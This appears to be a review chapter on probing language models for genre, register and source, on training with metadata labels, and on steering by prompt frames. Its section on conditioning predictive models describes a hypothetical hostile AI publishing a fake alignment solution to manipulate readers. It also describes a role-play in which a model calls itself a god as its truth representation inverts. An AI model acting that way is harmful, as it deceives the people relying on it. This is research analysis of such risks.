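Researchers often use the difference between two group averages as the direction instead of training a probe. This difference contains everything that distinguishes the two sets of texts. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, measured how much of such a direction comes from the researcher's choice of wording. Noël wrote six ways of presenting a prompt as a test and six of presenting it as ordinary use, and put the same task texts inside all of them. Pairing each test version with each ordinary-use version gave 36 directions for each of ten models.

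Two directions built from the same combination on separate halves of the tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. Directions from different combinations had a cosine of 0.37. The choice of combination also affected whether the probe's score rose or fell with model size. Across four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between score and size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, and it was positive for 21 combinations and negative for 15. Extreme correlations arise easily with only four models, but the trend for a given combination was largely the same on separate halves of the test prompts.

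The same problem should affect a direction for legal prose. A researcher could contrast statutes with novels, contracts with forum threads, or court opinions with news, and get three rather different directions. Averaging over many contrasts helps. If each direction consists of a common part and an unrelated part of its own, and any two have a cosine of $\rho$, then the average of $K$ directions has a cosine with the common part of

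$$\sqrt{\frac{\rho}{\rho + (1-\rho)/K}}.$$

With $\rho = 0.37$, this is 0.61 for a single direction and 0.92 for the average of nine. The common part still includes any confound that all the contrasts share. If the legal texts are always longer, the average will contain length as well as legal prose.

Noël also tested the public set of 400 prompts, labeled as tests or ordinary use, on which these probes are scored. A classifier based only on word counts reached an AUC of 0.993, and one based only on length reached 0.60. Words such as "choice" and "say" indicated a test, while "write" and "me" indicated ordinary use. Nayan and colleagues used the same set to argue that models represent the distinction regardless of wording. Their probe kept an AUC of at least 0.98 on rewritten prompts, although the accuracy of one model's own answers dropped from 57.5 to 33.8 per cent. The probe's result is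 weak evidence for their claim unless a word-count classifier fails on the rewritten prompts, because these may keep the words that indicate each label.

The scoring rule used in this work also inflates scores. It uses the layer where the AUC is furthest from 0.5, whether above or below, so even a useless direction gets a positive score. When Noël scrambled the labels used to find one published set of directions, the resulting directions scored 70 to 116 per cent of the published values under the same rule. A genre probe reported at its best layer should also be compared with one trained on scrambled labels, even if its scores are high enough that the effect is small.

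### Moving a probe between medical registers

Rewriting the same content in several registers separates register from topic much better than sampling different documents does. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, did this for probes that detect whether a medical answer is correct. They took 500 MedQA exam questions, each with a right and a wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote every pair four ways, as textbook prose, a patient's message, a clinical note and a colloquial post with fillers such as "tbh".

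The researchers trained probes on the textbook versions, using four assistant models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The probes' average AUC on new textbook questions was 0.775. They then changed one property at a time.

| What changed | Average drop in AUC |
|---|---|
| Medical specialty | 0.03 |
| Register | 0.10 |
| Corpus, to MMLU-medical | 0.12 |
| Corpus, to MedMCQA | 0.21 |

Mishra and colleagues describe the probes as largely robust to register. This overstates the result a little, since the drop removes about a third of the probes' margin over chance, and it ranges from 0.08 to 0.16 with other ways of choosing the layer. Clinical notes, with their fragments and abbreviations, caused the largest drop in every model. Training on all four registers recovered about 0.06 on the three unfamiliar ones, so part of the direction for correctness in textbook prose is specific to that register.

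Changing the corpus to MedMCQA hurt the medical probes' performance most, but format wasn't the reason. Rewriting 100 MedMCQA questions in the style of MedQA barely changed the AUC, from 0.561 to 0.559. Format decided almost everything in Devbunova's result because it was correlated with the label in the standard training set. In MedQA, right and wrong answers had the same format, so format couldn't help the medical probes tell them apart. A probe tends to depend on whatever features helped it in training, and researchers can influence which ones those are through their choice of examples.

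Rewrites by a language model may also differ from human writing. A second rewriter, Gemini 3 Flash, gave a similar average drop of 0.08. On 84 questions that people had posted online, the probes scored 0.70 and 0.68 for the two larger models but only 0.61 and 0.54 for the smaller ones. The results therefore carry over to human writing in some models.

These probes detect correctness, so the study doesn't show whether the models represent register. The rewrites would suit a register probe because every question appears in all four registers, so a probe couldn't infer the label from topic. It could still infer the label from individual words, since a classifier that looked for "tbh" and "lol" would recognise many colloquial posts without any language model.

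### A design that would settle a case

To test whether a base model represents the register of court opinions, a researcher could take several hundred legal disputes and have a language model write up each one as a court opinion, a news report, a forum post and an encyclopedia entry, all of similar length and without headings or lists. All versions of a dispute should go together in either the training or the test data.

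The same rewriter should produce all four versions. If the court opinions were human originals and the rest were rewrites, a probe could succeed by detecting model-written text. If different models wrote different registers, it could succeed by detecting which model wrote each text. In one of Mansour and Heckel's experiments, a classifier separated answers by Qwen-2.5-7B from answers by GPT-4o with 97.4 per cent accuracy. Using two rewriters, each for all four registers, would show whether the probe depends on one rewriter's style.

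The main test should use human-written documents from sources absent from training, such as opinions from another court and reports from another newspaper. Text-only classifiers trained on the same rewrites should be tested on the same documents. If the probe scores 0.90 and the best text-only classifier scores 0.88, word statistics can explain nearly all of the probe's result. If the best text-only classifier scores 0.65 against the same probe score, the activations provide information that those statistics don't.

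Controlling for vocabulary takes a further step, because an opinion and a forum post can't use all the same words. The researcher could place an identical paragraph, such as a plain summary of the facts, after the opening of each version and apply the probe only to that paragraph's tokens. A classifier given only the paragraph's text could do no better than chance, so the probe could succeed only by using information that attention had carried over from the opening. That information might still be traces of individual words, so the test should also include openings from new sources.

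Even if a probe passes all these tests, the model may not use the information the probe reads. Finding out requires an intervention. Nayan and colleagues added a direction for test context at three layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. This changed the model's behaviour on three tasks, while random vectors of matched size did not. The random vectors are a valuable control, but they don't establish what the direction represents, because a direction for multiple-choice format might have had the same effects.

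An intervention can also change more than its target. Mueller and colleagues strengthened the sparse-autoencoder feature most closely related to a concept. For every type of autoencoder they tested, the total change in other concepts was, on average, larger than the intended change, even though the features had looked well separated when the researchers measured only what activated them.

To test this with the rewritten disputes, the researcher gives the model the opening of a court opinion and measures the probability of four continuations: the opinion and news versions of the same dispute, and the opinion and news versions of a different one. Shifting the activations from the opinion average towards the news average should make both news continuations more likely relative to the opinion ones, and by more than a random vector of the same length does. It should hardly change how much more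 likely the model is to continue with the same dispute than with the different one. If that changes too, the direction contains content as well as register.

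## Models trained with the source written above the text

The models in the preceding sections mostly learned from documents with no note of their source. In metadata conditioning, developers train a model on documents with a label attached, such as a web address, a topic or a quality score. Such a model has less need to infer the source from the text, and researchers can use probes to test whether it still learns to do so.

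Most developers put the label before the text and mask the loss on the label's tokens, so the model learns to predict the document given the label, but is not trained to predict the label. If the label comes after the text and counts towards the loss, the model learns to predict it from the document. Since users rarely supply a label, developers also train on some unlabeled text, either mixed in throughout or in a final phase.

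### Control codes

The method goes back to Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*. They trained a model with 1.63 billion parameters on 140 gigabytes of text, and the first token of every training sequence was a control code for its domain, such as Wikipedia, Project Gutenberg, Amazon reviews or one of 45 Reddit forums. Given the prompt "A knife", the model wrote about a screaming woman and a spider when the code was for a horror forum, and wrote a review praising a kitchen knife, with a rating of 4.0, when the code was for reviews.

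Some web pages also came with their full address, and the model could match its text to addresses that didn't exist. Keskar and colleagues made up CNN addresses about a US president meeting a British prime minister. The model wrote about Bush and Blair when the address had a 2007 date, and about Trump and May when it had a 2018 date. When the address contained "star-spotted", the model wrote astronomy news for CNN and a celebrity sighting for an entertainment site. Keskar and colleagues selected these examples and didn't report a success rate.

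The codes also give a way to compute a posterior over sources. For a text $x$ and a code $c$,

$$p(c \mid x) \propto p(x \mid c)\, p(c),$$

so one can run the model on the same text once for each code and compare the probabilities. When Keskar and colleagues set $p(c)$ to each domain's share of the training data, large domains dominated, so they gave every code the same prior instead. (A domain a hundred times larger than another starts 4.6 nats ahead, which a short sentence may not overcome.) The results were fragile. "Global warming is a lie." pointed to forums for unpopular opinions and conspiracies, but without the full stop the top two were forums for simple explanations and science.

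This posterior comes from comparing many runs of the model. It is not evidence that CTRL's activations contain such a posterior, because the model always received the code and so never had to infer it.

### A web address above every document

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, applied the idea to ordinary web data. For the first 90 per cent of training, they put the website's domain name at the start of each document and excluded it from the loss. They left the domain names out for the last 10 per cent, the cooldown. They named the method MeCo, for "metadata conditioning then cooldown".

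The table shows average scores on ten benchmarks. Each prompt had five worked examples and no label. All the models have 1.6 billion parameters and, except in the second row, trained on 160 billion tokens.

| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| No labels | 55.7 |
| No labels, 240 billion tokens | 56.7 |
| Domain names, then cooldown (MeCo) | 56.7 |
| Domain names on a random 90 per cent of the data | 56.4 |
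| Domain names throughout, no unlabeled text | 50.3 |
| Only the ending, such as "org", then cooldown | 56.2 |
| A random string for each domain, then cooldown | 56.7 |
| Topics written by a language model, then cooldown | 56.6 |

MeCo matched a standard model trained on 50% more text. Models of other sizes improved less, by 0.2 points with 600 million parameters and by 0.6 points with either 3 billion or 8 billion. When the researchers repeated the last tenth of the standard training on different data, the average score varied by only about 0.1 points, though repeating the whole run would probably show more variation.

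The model trained with MeCo was no better than the standard model at predicting unlabeled text (perplexity 13.3 versus 13.2), so the benchmark gain is not evidence that it became better at inferring sources.

Random strings worked as well as real source names, which suggests that the benefit comes from grouping documents by source rather than from the meaning of a name like "Wikipedia".

The model trained only on labeled text did badly without labels, and two of the ten benchmarks account for about three quarters of the drop in its scores. It may have been unable to infer the source, or a document without a label may have been unlike anything in its training data. The scores don't show which explanation is correct. Including a small share of unlabeled text in training was enough to prevent the drop.

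### Real and invented addresses in the prompt

MeCo models still respond to web addresses after the cooldown. Gao, Wettig and colleagues placed an address before benchmark questions, either that of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts, or that of Fact Monster, a trivia site. This time the prompts contained no worked examples.

| Address | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
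|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.6 | 43.2 | 54.7 | 48.4 |
| 4chan | 66.7 | 41.1 | 53.6 | 47.8 |
| Fact Monster | 70.7 | 45.7 | 60.9 | 52.4 |

Each benchmark has at most 1,000 questions, so differences of one or two points could be due to chance. The 7.3-point difference between the two addresses on CommonsenseQA is too large to be explained that way.

Invented addresses helped too. The researchers made up an address to suit each benchmark, such as "factquizmaster" for OpenBookQA, and used it with five worked examples. MeCo's average rose from 56.7 to 57.2, while the standard model's barely changed (55.7 to 55.8). On CommonsenseQA, MeCo gained 1.4 points from its invented address, compared with 6.2 from Fact Monster without examples. The gain may be smaller because five quiz questions already identify the text as a quiz, though the addresses also differ.

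An invented address can work because it is split into several tokens, and "fact" and "quiz" also occur in real addresses. A model trained with random strings instead of addresses would have no familiar parts to use, even though it did equally well without labels.

The address of English Wikipedia made generated text less toxic in both MeCo and the standard model, according to an automatic classifier, but the effect was stronger in MeCo. A model can therefore respond to addresses even without this kind of training. The next section covers such frames in models trained without labels.

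A model can answer well without a label and still rely heavily on it when it is present. In *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, Jia and Wu (2026) fine-tuned models on multiple-choice questions in which the note "Reward: 5" always marked the right option. When they moved the note to a wrong option, the models chose that option for 97 to 100 per cent of questions. Without notes, the same models averaged 72 to 78 per cent correct.

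### Labels that speed up training

In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) compared full web addresses, quality scores, and topics with formats as labels, using the 24 topics and 24 formats of Wettig and colleagues. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages and left 10 per cent of the data unlabeled throughout. Only full addresses helped, and a model trained with them needed 60 billion tokens to match the standard model's score after 100 billion. They also tried MeCo and found no gain over standard training, possibly because their data, models and evaluation differed from those in the original work.

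A follow-up, *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), added more detailed labels and tried placing them after the text. The table gives average scores on nine benchmarks. The standard model scored 46.7.

| Label | Before the text | After the text |
|---|---|---|
| Full web address | 47.7 | 46.8 |
| Quality score, 3 levels | 46.6 | 47.1 |
| Quality score, two digits (25 to 50) | 47.3 | 46.8 |
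| Topic and format, 576 combinations | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Topic and format, free wording | 47.3 | 47.3 |

They conclude that a label before the text has to be fine-grained to help. The conclusion fits the left column and agrees with MeCo's result that the ending "org" helped less than the full domain name. It doesn't fit the right column, where the coarse quality score did better than the fine one. All these gains are one point or less.

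The document-type labels with 576 combinations made no difference in either position, possibly because a model can recognise broad formats from a few sentences and so gains little from the labels. An address also gives more information than the type of document. The average was 47.2 with only the domain and 46.9 with only the path, the part after the domain. The path often summarises the page, which lets the model copy words from it, so the faster fall in training loss with full addresses is weak evidence about the effect of source. In news text, an address also reveals the country and the outlet. *MAPLE* (2026) suggests that this is why addresses probably provided most of the benefit of geographic labels.

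### Labels that give control over output

Topic and format labels were more useful for steering. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi used classifier-free guidance, which exaggerates the difference that a label makes to each prediction. For a label $c$ and a strength $\gamma$, the model samples the next token from

$$p_\gamma(y) \propto p(y \mid x) \left(\frac{p(y \mid x, c)}{p(y \mid x)}\right)^{\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma = 0$ the label has no effect, and $\gamma = 1$ is the same as writing the label in the prompt. Suppose writing a fashion label in the prompt raises the probability of "makeup" from 0.0001 to 0.001. With $\gamma = 2$, the label raises it to 0.01 instead, before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. When the prompt was about why Julius Caesar was assassinated and the label was for a personal blog on fashion and beauty, the output with $\gamma = 2$ gave his taste in makeup as the reason.

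Guidance has a simple reading in terms of the posterior. If the labeled and unlabeled predictions are consistent with each other, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{p(y \mid x, c)}{p(y \mid x)} = \frac{p(c \mid x, y)}{p(c \mid x)}.$$

The right-hand side is the factor by which the token $y$ would raise the probability that the text has label $c$. Guidance therefore favours tokens in proportion to how strongly they indicate the label.

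Models trained with each kind of label continued 50 prompts on health and 50 on history, using guidance with $\gamma = 1.5$. GPT-4o rated the continuations from 1 to 10. These are the scores for each kind of label.

| Label | Health, no label | Health, guided | History, no label | History, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web address | 8.19 | 8.70 | 5.70 | 6.73 |
| Topic and format | 8.01 | 9.07 | 5.35 | 7.15 |
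| Quality score | 8.20 | 8.69 | 5.36 | 6.45 |

Topic and format labels gave the largest gains in both subjects. Writing them in the prompt without guidance had little effect, with scores of 8.26 and 5.23. But GPT-4o judged whether a continuation was coherent, correct, reasonable and relevant, not whether it read like the requested kind of document. The evidence for control over format consists of a few examples. After "Paris is known for", the news article label led to dated facts about the composer Jules Massenet, and the spam or advertising label led to a recommendation of the city's fairs. The researchers describe format as having a subtler effect than topic.

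### Hidden labels in an artificial grammar

These experiments measured what models write, not what their activations represent. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, used artificial data to test whether training with labels affects a model's ability to recognise a source. Their grammars generate each sequence by starting from a single symbol and replacing every symbol with two or three others, five times. At each of the five levels, one of two rule sets applies to the whole sequence, so five yes-or-no labels identify which of 32 grammars produced it.

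The researchers trained small transformers with no labels, only the first label, the first three, or all five. In the labeled versions, half the sequences began with the labels and half with blanks. The loss never included the labels. At test time every sequence began with blanks, so the models had to rely on the text.

The researchers averaged activations over five consecutive tokens and trained one linear probe for each label. An answer counted as correct only if every label was right, so guessing would succeed 1 time in 8 for three labels and 1 time in 32 for five. After the first five tokens, probes on the models trained with three or five labels scored at about chance, while probes on the model trained without labels did clearly better. After 50 or 100 tokens the gap had largely closed. Layers 1, 5 and 8 showed a similar pattern to the last layer.

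They then gave each model the beginning of a sequence and checked whether its completion was grammatical. The table shows the share of grammatical completions.

| Labels in training | 1-token prompt | 5 tokens | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
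| 5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.82 |

Higuchi and colleagues explain both results by applying the mixture formula to the labels supplied in training. Labeled sequences train only the first factor, prediction with the labels known. The labels make this factor easier to learn, because knowing three of them leaves 4 possible grammars instead of 32. Only the unlabeled half of the data trains the second factor, the posterior over labels. A model with a poor posterior does badly on short prompts. A long prompt contains enough evidence for even a poor posterior to favor the right labels, so the model can make use of its better first factor. With 25-token prompts, training with one or three labels raised the share of grammatical completions from 0.82 to 0.88, but training with all five brought no clear benefit.

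However, a worse posterior after five tokens should also make the next prediction worse, and the losses were almost the same. At position 5, the loss was 0.8867 without labels and 0.8866 with all five, and at position 10 it was 0.7244 and 0.7248. The models trained without labels were therefore no better at predicting the next token, even where the probes and the completions differed most.

Part of this may be due to how the models generated text. With one-token prompts, training with one label gave an average of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.40. Five runs would give these figures if every completion was right in one run and wrong in the other four. Such all-or-nothing results suggest that the models always chose the most probable token, which allows only one completion for each prompt. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny change in their probabilities can switch the choice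 and spoil the completion but hardly affect the loss. The fall from 0.81 to 0.00 may therefore exaggerate the difference between the models. The grammar check also tests the posterior only indirectly, because it accepts sequences that mix the two sets of rules at a level.

The probe result doesn't depend on how the models generate text, but it covers only information that is encoded linearly. A model could predict well from short patterns of tokens without having a direction for each label. The experiment is good evidence that training with labels delays the point in a text at which a linear probe can detect the source, but weaker evidence that it makes the model worse at using information in the text.

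### Better probe scores on web text

On natural text, labels seem to have the opposite effect. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues probed their models for the author of a newspaper article (13 *Guardian* writers), the topic of a web page (20 topics) and its quality (3 levels). In an intermediate layer, the standard model had the lowest accuracy on all three tasks. As in the grammar experiment, the models received no label at test time, only an empty space for one.

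Several differences between the studies could explain this. The first is prompt length. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues read the activations at the 100th token, or at the end of shorter texts. The grammar experiment also found little harm from labels at that distance, so the two results need not conflict. Prompt length can explain why the harm disappeared, but it doesn't explain why the labeled web models did better than the standard one, since the labeled grammar models only caught up with the unlabeled one.

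The benchmark scores reported by Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi provide some evidence about length in natural text. The table shows each labeled model's average score relative to the standard model's, again with no label in the prompt.

| Label in training | No worked examples | Five worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| Full web address | +0.2 | +1.1 |
| Quality score | −0.9 | −0.1 |
| Topic and format | −0.4 | 0.0 |

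Every labeled model did relatively better with the longer prompts, as expected from the grammar experiment. The differences are small, though, and may not be due to length alone, because the worked examples that make the prompts longer also show the model what the task is.

The web study also used small neural networks with three layers as probes, instead of linear probes. If labeled training leaves the source in a nonlinear form, a linear probe could perform at chance even when a neural network succeeds. This might explain some of the failure in the grammar experiment, but not why the standard web model did worst, since it had the same kind of probe as the others. If anything, a more powerful probe should narrow the gap between models, because it can compute more of the answer itself.

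In the grammar experiment, the probes tested for the same labels that the model had received in training. In the web study, they often tested for something else, such as the author when the label was a web address. An address groups pages that share a style, so a model that has learned those groups might well represent style better. But probes for quality also did better on the model trained with a fine-grained quality score before each text than on the standard model. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that supplying a label stops a model from learning to infer it, especially as only 10 per cent of that model's training data was unlabeled, compared with half in the grammar experiment.

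Greater general ability might also explain the labeled models' higher probe accuracy. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a more capable model of about the same size, gave higher probe accuracy than either the standard model or the one trained with addresses, and Qwen2.5-7B did better still. But general ability can't be the whole explanation, because coarse labels improved accuracy on the topic probes without raising the average benchmark score.

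Prompt length is therefore the best-supported way to reconcile the two studies, but no one has tested it directly on web text. The web study also had no task that involved identifying a page's format. A direct test would train linear and nonlinear probes for format on the same web models after 5, 10, 25 and 100 tokens of text. If labels delay recognition in natural text too, the standard model should do best after 5 tokens and lose its lead by 100.

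## What framing a prompt as a document can and cannot do

A web address, title, byline or date at the top of a prompt can present it as the start of a certain kind of document, and a base model should continue it as it would any document that opens that way. Models trained without source labels still respond to a web address, though less strongly than models trained with such labels.

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) proposed using frames to get useful work safely from very capable predictors. They think having a model predict what an AI system would write is dangerous, because that system might not be safe. They suggest instead writing the opening of a document that a skilled person would have written and letting the model predict the rest. Their main example is research on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend.

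They tried a simple version with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022. Given the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", the model wrote that no single solution exists. When they put "ARC Technical Report" before the title, it wrote an introduction announcing a full solution. (ARC is the Alignment Research Center, a research organisation.)

The second text claims more than the first but doesn't solve anything. As Hubinger and colleagues point out, a prompt can supply only observations, such as a report with this title, and the model has to infer the circumstances behind them. Reports that claim to solve a hard problem are far more common than reports that do solve it. Framing the prompt as such a report therefore makes the model much more likely to claim a solution but hardly more likely to produce one.

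### Fiction, prompts and AI authors

A model may infer circumstances that the user didn't intend. For example, a text presented as the definitive textbook on alignment could be a serious book or an April Fools' post. A very unlikely text may also look like a prompt written for a language model, and the model might then just extend the prompt. Hubinger and colleagues consider these problems minor. They suggest adding more observations, such as news coverage from reliable sources, until only the intended reading is plausible.

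They are much more worried that the model will infer an AI author. In 1990, an exceptionally strong chess game was almost certainly played by exceptional humans, but by 2022 it was almost certainly played by a computer. The same could happen with research, and the more impressive the document a user asks for, the more likely an AI author becomes.

Suppose a model assigns a probability of one in a million to people solving alignment within a year, and one in ten thousand to a hostile AI already existing that would publish a fake solution. If the prompt presents a solution published this year, it is a hundred times more likely to be fake than real by these estimates. The model would then write its best guess at a text designed to manipulate the reader. Hubinger and colleagues discuss several remedies, including asking only for work that people could plausibly have produced.

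### A paper from 2040

A base model processes the tokens of a heading like any other tokens. In the sum of log-odds for one kind of document over another, the frame contributes one term and the body of the prompt contributes many, so the body can outweigh the frame. For example, a dragon in the body can outweigh a news dateline at the top. A few dozen ordinary tokens may be enough. The model's own output soon makes up most of the text, so any drift towards another kind of document becomes further evidence for that kind.

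A frame also can't select a kind of document that the model gives no weight to. Suppose 1,000 documents in the training data have the heading of a research paper from 2040. None of them is genuine, because developers collected the data before 2040. The table shows where they came from and how many still match as the prompt becomes more specific. All the numbers are invented.

| Origin | Heading from 2040 | Also opens with a sober abstract | Also cites work from the 2030s |
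|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction | 700 | 14 | 7 |
| Real papers with the wrong date | 200 | 100 | 0 |
| Tests and exercises | 100 | 20 | 3 |
| Genuine papers from 2040 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Given the heading alone, the model should assign fiction a probability of 70 per cent. If the user adds a sober abstract, 75 per cent of the documents that still fit the prompt are real papers with the wrong date, perhaps from 2004, so the better imitation would produce older science. Adding citations from the 2030s rules out the misdated papers, but the probability of fiction then returns to 70 per cent.

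A real network generalises, so it may give some weight to genuine papers from 2040 even though its training data contains none. Suppose it gives them the weight of one extra document, and that a genuine paper would certainly have the abstract and the citations. It would then assign a probability of 1 in 135 to a genuine paper after the abstract, and 1 in 11 after the citations. Even if the model assigned nearly all its probability to a genuine paper, it would still have to predict what researchers will know in 2040.

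Hubinger and colleagues looked for signs of this problem by asking a version of GPT-3.5 whether excerpts from newspaper articles were authentic. The model often rejected an excerpt dated after 2022 that it had accepted with an earlier date. But its answers were erratic. It could reject an article dated 2050 but accept the same article dated 2100, and it accepted a report of snow in New York in July. The researchers conclude only weakly that the model treated text about the future as fiction.

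They suggest that developers train on documents in chronological order, so that the model always predicts text written later than anything it has seen. They also suggest marking every document with its true date and web address. A future date would then be a new value in a familiar field, which might work for the same reason that invented web addresses did.

### Stating the year

A date can change one part of a model's behaviour and leave another almost unchanged. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026), van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues measured in two ways which year a model treats as current. They asked the model directly, and they gave it openings such as "In 1960 there" and recorded the tense of the next verb. The year implied by the tenses is the first for which "is" or "will" becomes more likely than "was".

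Researchers fine-tuned OLMo2-1B, a small open model, with a system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) that gave the year. They tested it with all 351 years from 1900 to 2250. When asked for the year, the model output the one in the prompt in 94.6 per cent of cases, but its tenses matched that year in only 1.7 per cent. For example, when the prompt gave the year as 2041, the model output 2041 but switched from the past tense at 2024. Its tenses implied a year between 2019 and 2030 whatever year the prompt gave.

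Some larger models did better. Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.5-9B both gave the stated year every time, but the 27B model's tenses matched it for 53.3 per cent of the years and the 9B model's for only about 1 per cent. These prompts were instructions rather than document headings, so a base model might respond differently to a dated paper. Still, a model could well date a paper 2040 and write about 2030 as the future.

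*Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) reports that prompts asking a model to ignore everything after an earlier date also work only partly. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) reports better results from prompts built around recall. These prompts helped most with counterfactual questions, where the knowledge the model should ignore is only causally related to the question. So a direct instruction may suppress a later event while the event's consequences still influence the answer.

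### Naming a source

In *According to*, Weller, Marone and colleagues (2023) provide the best direct evidence that naming a source affects a model's wording. They added instructions to questions, such as to use only information attributable to Wikipedia, and measured what share of the 25-character sequences in the model's output appear exactly in Wikipedia. Random documents from the Pile score about 17 per cent. The table gives ChatGPT's scores on three sets of questions.

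| Added instruction | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.8 | 28.3 | 24.1 |
| Use only information attributable to Wikipedia | 37.0 | 30.4 | 28.0 |
| Use information from Reddit | 26.5 | 22.4 | 21.9 |
| Use information from GitHub | 28.2 | 23.2 | 24.3 |
| Use no information from Wikipedia | 32.0 | 26.8 | 24.7 |

On the first two sets, naming Reddit lowered the score more than naming Wikipedia raised it, probably because ChatGPT's usual explanations already resemble an encyclopedia. Forbidding Wikipedia had much less effect than naming Reddit. This may be because a source's name mainly changes the style of the answer, but the score measures matching wording and can't separate style from content.

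The instructions also worked for more specialised sources. On questions about tax cases, naming the US tax code raised the share of the model's output that appeared in the code from 4.4 to 13.3 per cent, and the share of correct answers from 52 to 55 per cent. On Natural Questions, naming Wikipedia raised accuracy by only one percentage point.

Text that quotes a source more closely can still be wrong. An instruction-trained version of the open model GPT-J was asked to complete the slogan of Smokey Bear, who warns Americans about forest fires. With the Wikipedia instruction, it answered "Only you can remember" and added a passage on human memory. That passage was closer to Wikipedia's wording than the explanation it gave without the instruction.

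### Truth in role-play and in stories

Context can also change how a model represents true and false statements. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe on Gemma 3 27B, an assistant model, to separate right from wrong answers to yes-or-no questions. Some training examples came from an "opposite day" game in which the model has to give wrong answers, so the probe couldn't succeed just by detecting which answer the prompt called for.

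The model then received a prewritten conversation in which it praises the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. By the end, the probe rated wrong answers about chakras as more factual than right ones, while its ratings for basic science questions hardly changed. The model's accuracy on the chakra questions fell from 77.8 per cent to zero. In another script, two language models argued about whether they were conscious, and the ratings switched back and forth as the speaker changed. The effects were somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma and small in the 4-billion-parameter one.

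Stories had much less effect. After a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, the ratings for questions on that topic barely moved. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that models adapt more to a role they have played than to openly fictional text. But the position of the questions may also explain the difference. In the story tests, the model wrote a story at the user's request and the user asked questions after it had ended, so a good predictor should answer about the real world. In the role-play, the questions were part of the scene. A fairer test would have a character ask the question inside the story.

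False statements earlier in a text can influence a model without any role-play. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) reports that false sentences affect what pretrained models predict next. This fits the idea that a model infers how reliable a document is. The effect of context seems to depend on its content, since *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) found that relevant context usually changed the direction that represents truth more than random context did.

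### Signs of machine writing

Hubinger and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 ended an article it wrote on the future of AI by attributing it to "an AI writer". When they asked for the author before the article began, the model wrote "Sophia". They suggest that it may have recognised its own output as machine-written. This is weak evidence, because Sophia is also the name of a well-known robot, and the model's training as an assistant could have made it more likely to describe itself as an AI.

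There is much better evidence that a base model's activations contain the information needed to recognise machine-written text. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) used published features for Gemma-2-2B that nobody had trained for this task. They fitted a linear classifier to each feature's highest strength in each of about 610,000 documents written by people or by AI. The table compares its AUC with that of two other classifiers. Only the first column uses texts similar to the training data.

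| Classifier | COLING, similar texts | COLING, second set | COLING, third set | RAID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic features of the text | 0.819 | 0.801 | 0.777 | 0.775 |
| Gemma-2-2B fine-tuned as a detector | 0.998 | 0.925 | 0.856 | 0.936 |
| SAE features of base Gemma-2-2B | 0.971 | 0.962 | 0.942 | 0.952 |

The base model's features worked better on unfamiliar collections than a copy of the model fine-tuned for the task. They also clearly outperformed the text-only classifier, which used over 930 features such as punctuation and function words. But that classifier did not use ordinary vocabulary, so part of the gap could come from individual words that AI systems overuse.

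*Steer-to-Detect* (Liang and Li, 2026) reports that human and machine texts overlap considerably when activations are averaged over the last layers. Adding a learned vector at an intermediate layer separated the two groups better. The vector is the same for every text, so it contains no information about who wrote a particular one. The later layers must therefore have amplified differences already in the activations.

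A predictor could use the same information. On RAID, the base-model features caught 86.4 per cent of machine-written texts at a threshold that flagged 5 per cent of human ones. A flag therefore multiplies the odds of an AI author by about 17, so if one document in 20 of a given kind is machine-written, a flag raises the probability from 5 to 48 per cent. A predictor that recognised machine writing this well could start on a human-written report and, after producing some text of its own, give about even odds that the author is an AI. However, both studies built detectors, and neither tested whether the information affects next-token predictions.

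### Steering instead of framing

A researcher can also steer a model by adding a direction to its activations instead of writing a frame. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) say in *Steer Like the LLM* that this often works less well than prompting. They found that a prompt changes the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, and that popular steering methods don't reproduce this pattern. When they trained small models to estimate how strongly to steer at each token, steering improved and compared favourably with prompting on two of their three benchmarks.

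Style is hard to reduce to one direction. Tran, Bao and Carpuat (2026), in *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?*, had models rewrite text in the style of a sample by another author. With a simple prompt, the models scored high on style, but by copying the sample's wording. For steering, the researchers found separate directions for tone, perspective, structure and figurative language. They found the direction for tone, for instance, by comparing activations on the sample with those on a paraphrase that reversed its tone.

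Steering with all four directions matched the target style better than two methods that don't separate these aspects, on every measure for both Reddit and Twitter posts. The directions overlapped but partly conflicted, so averaging them cancelled out some of the style. A genre such as the court opinion also combines tone, structure and vocabulary, so a single "legal" direction may capture less of it than a well-written opening paragraph does.

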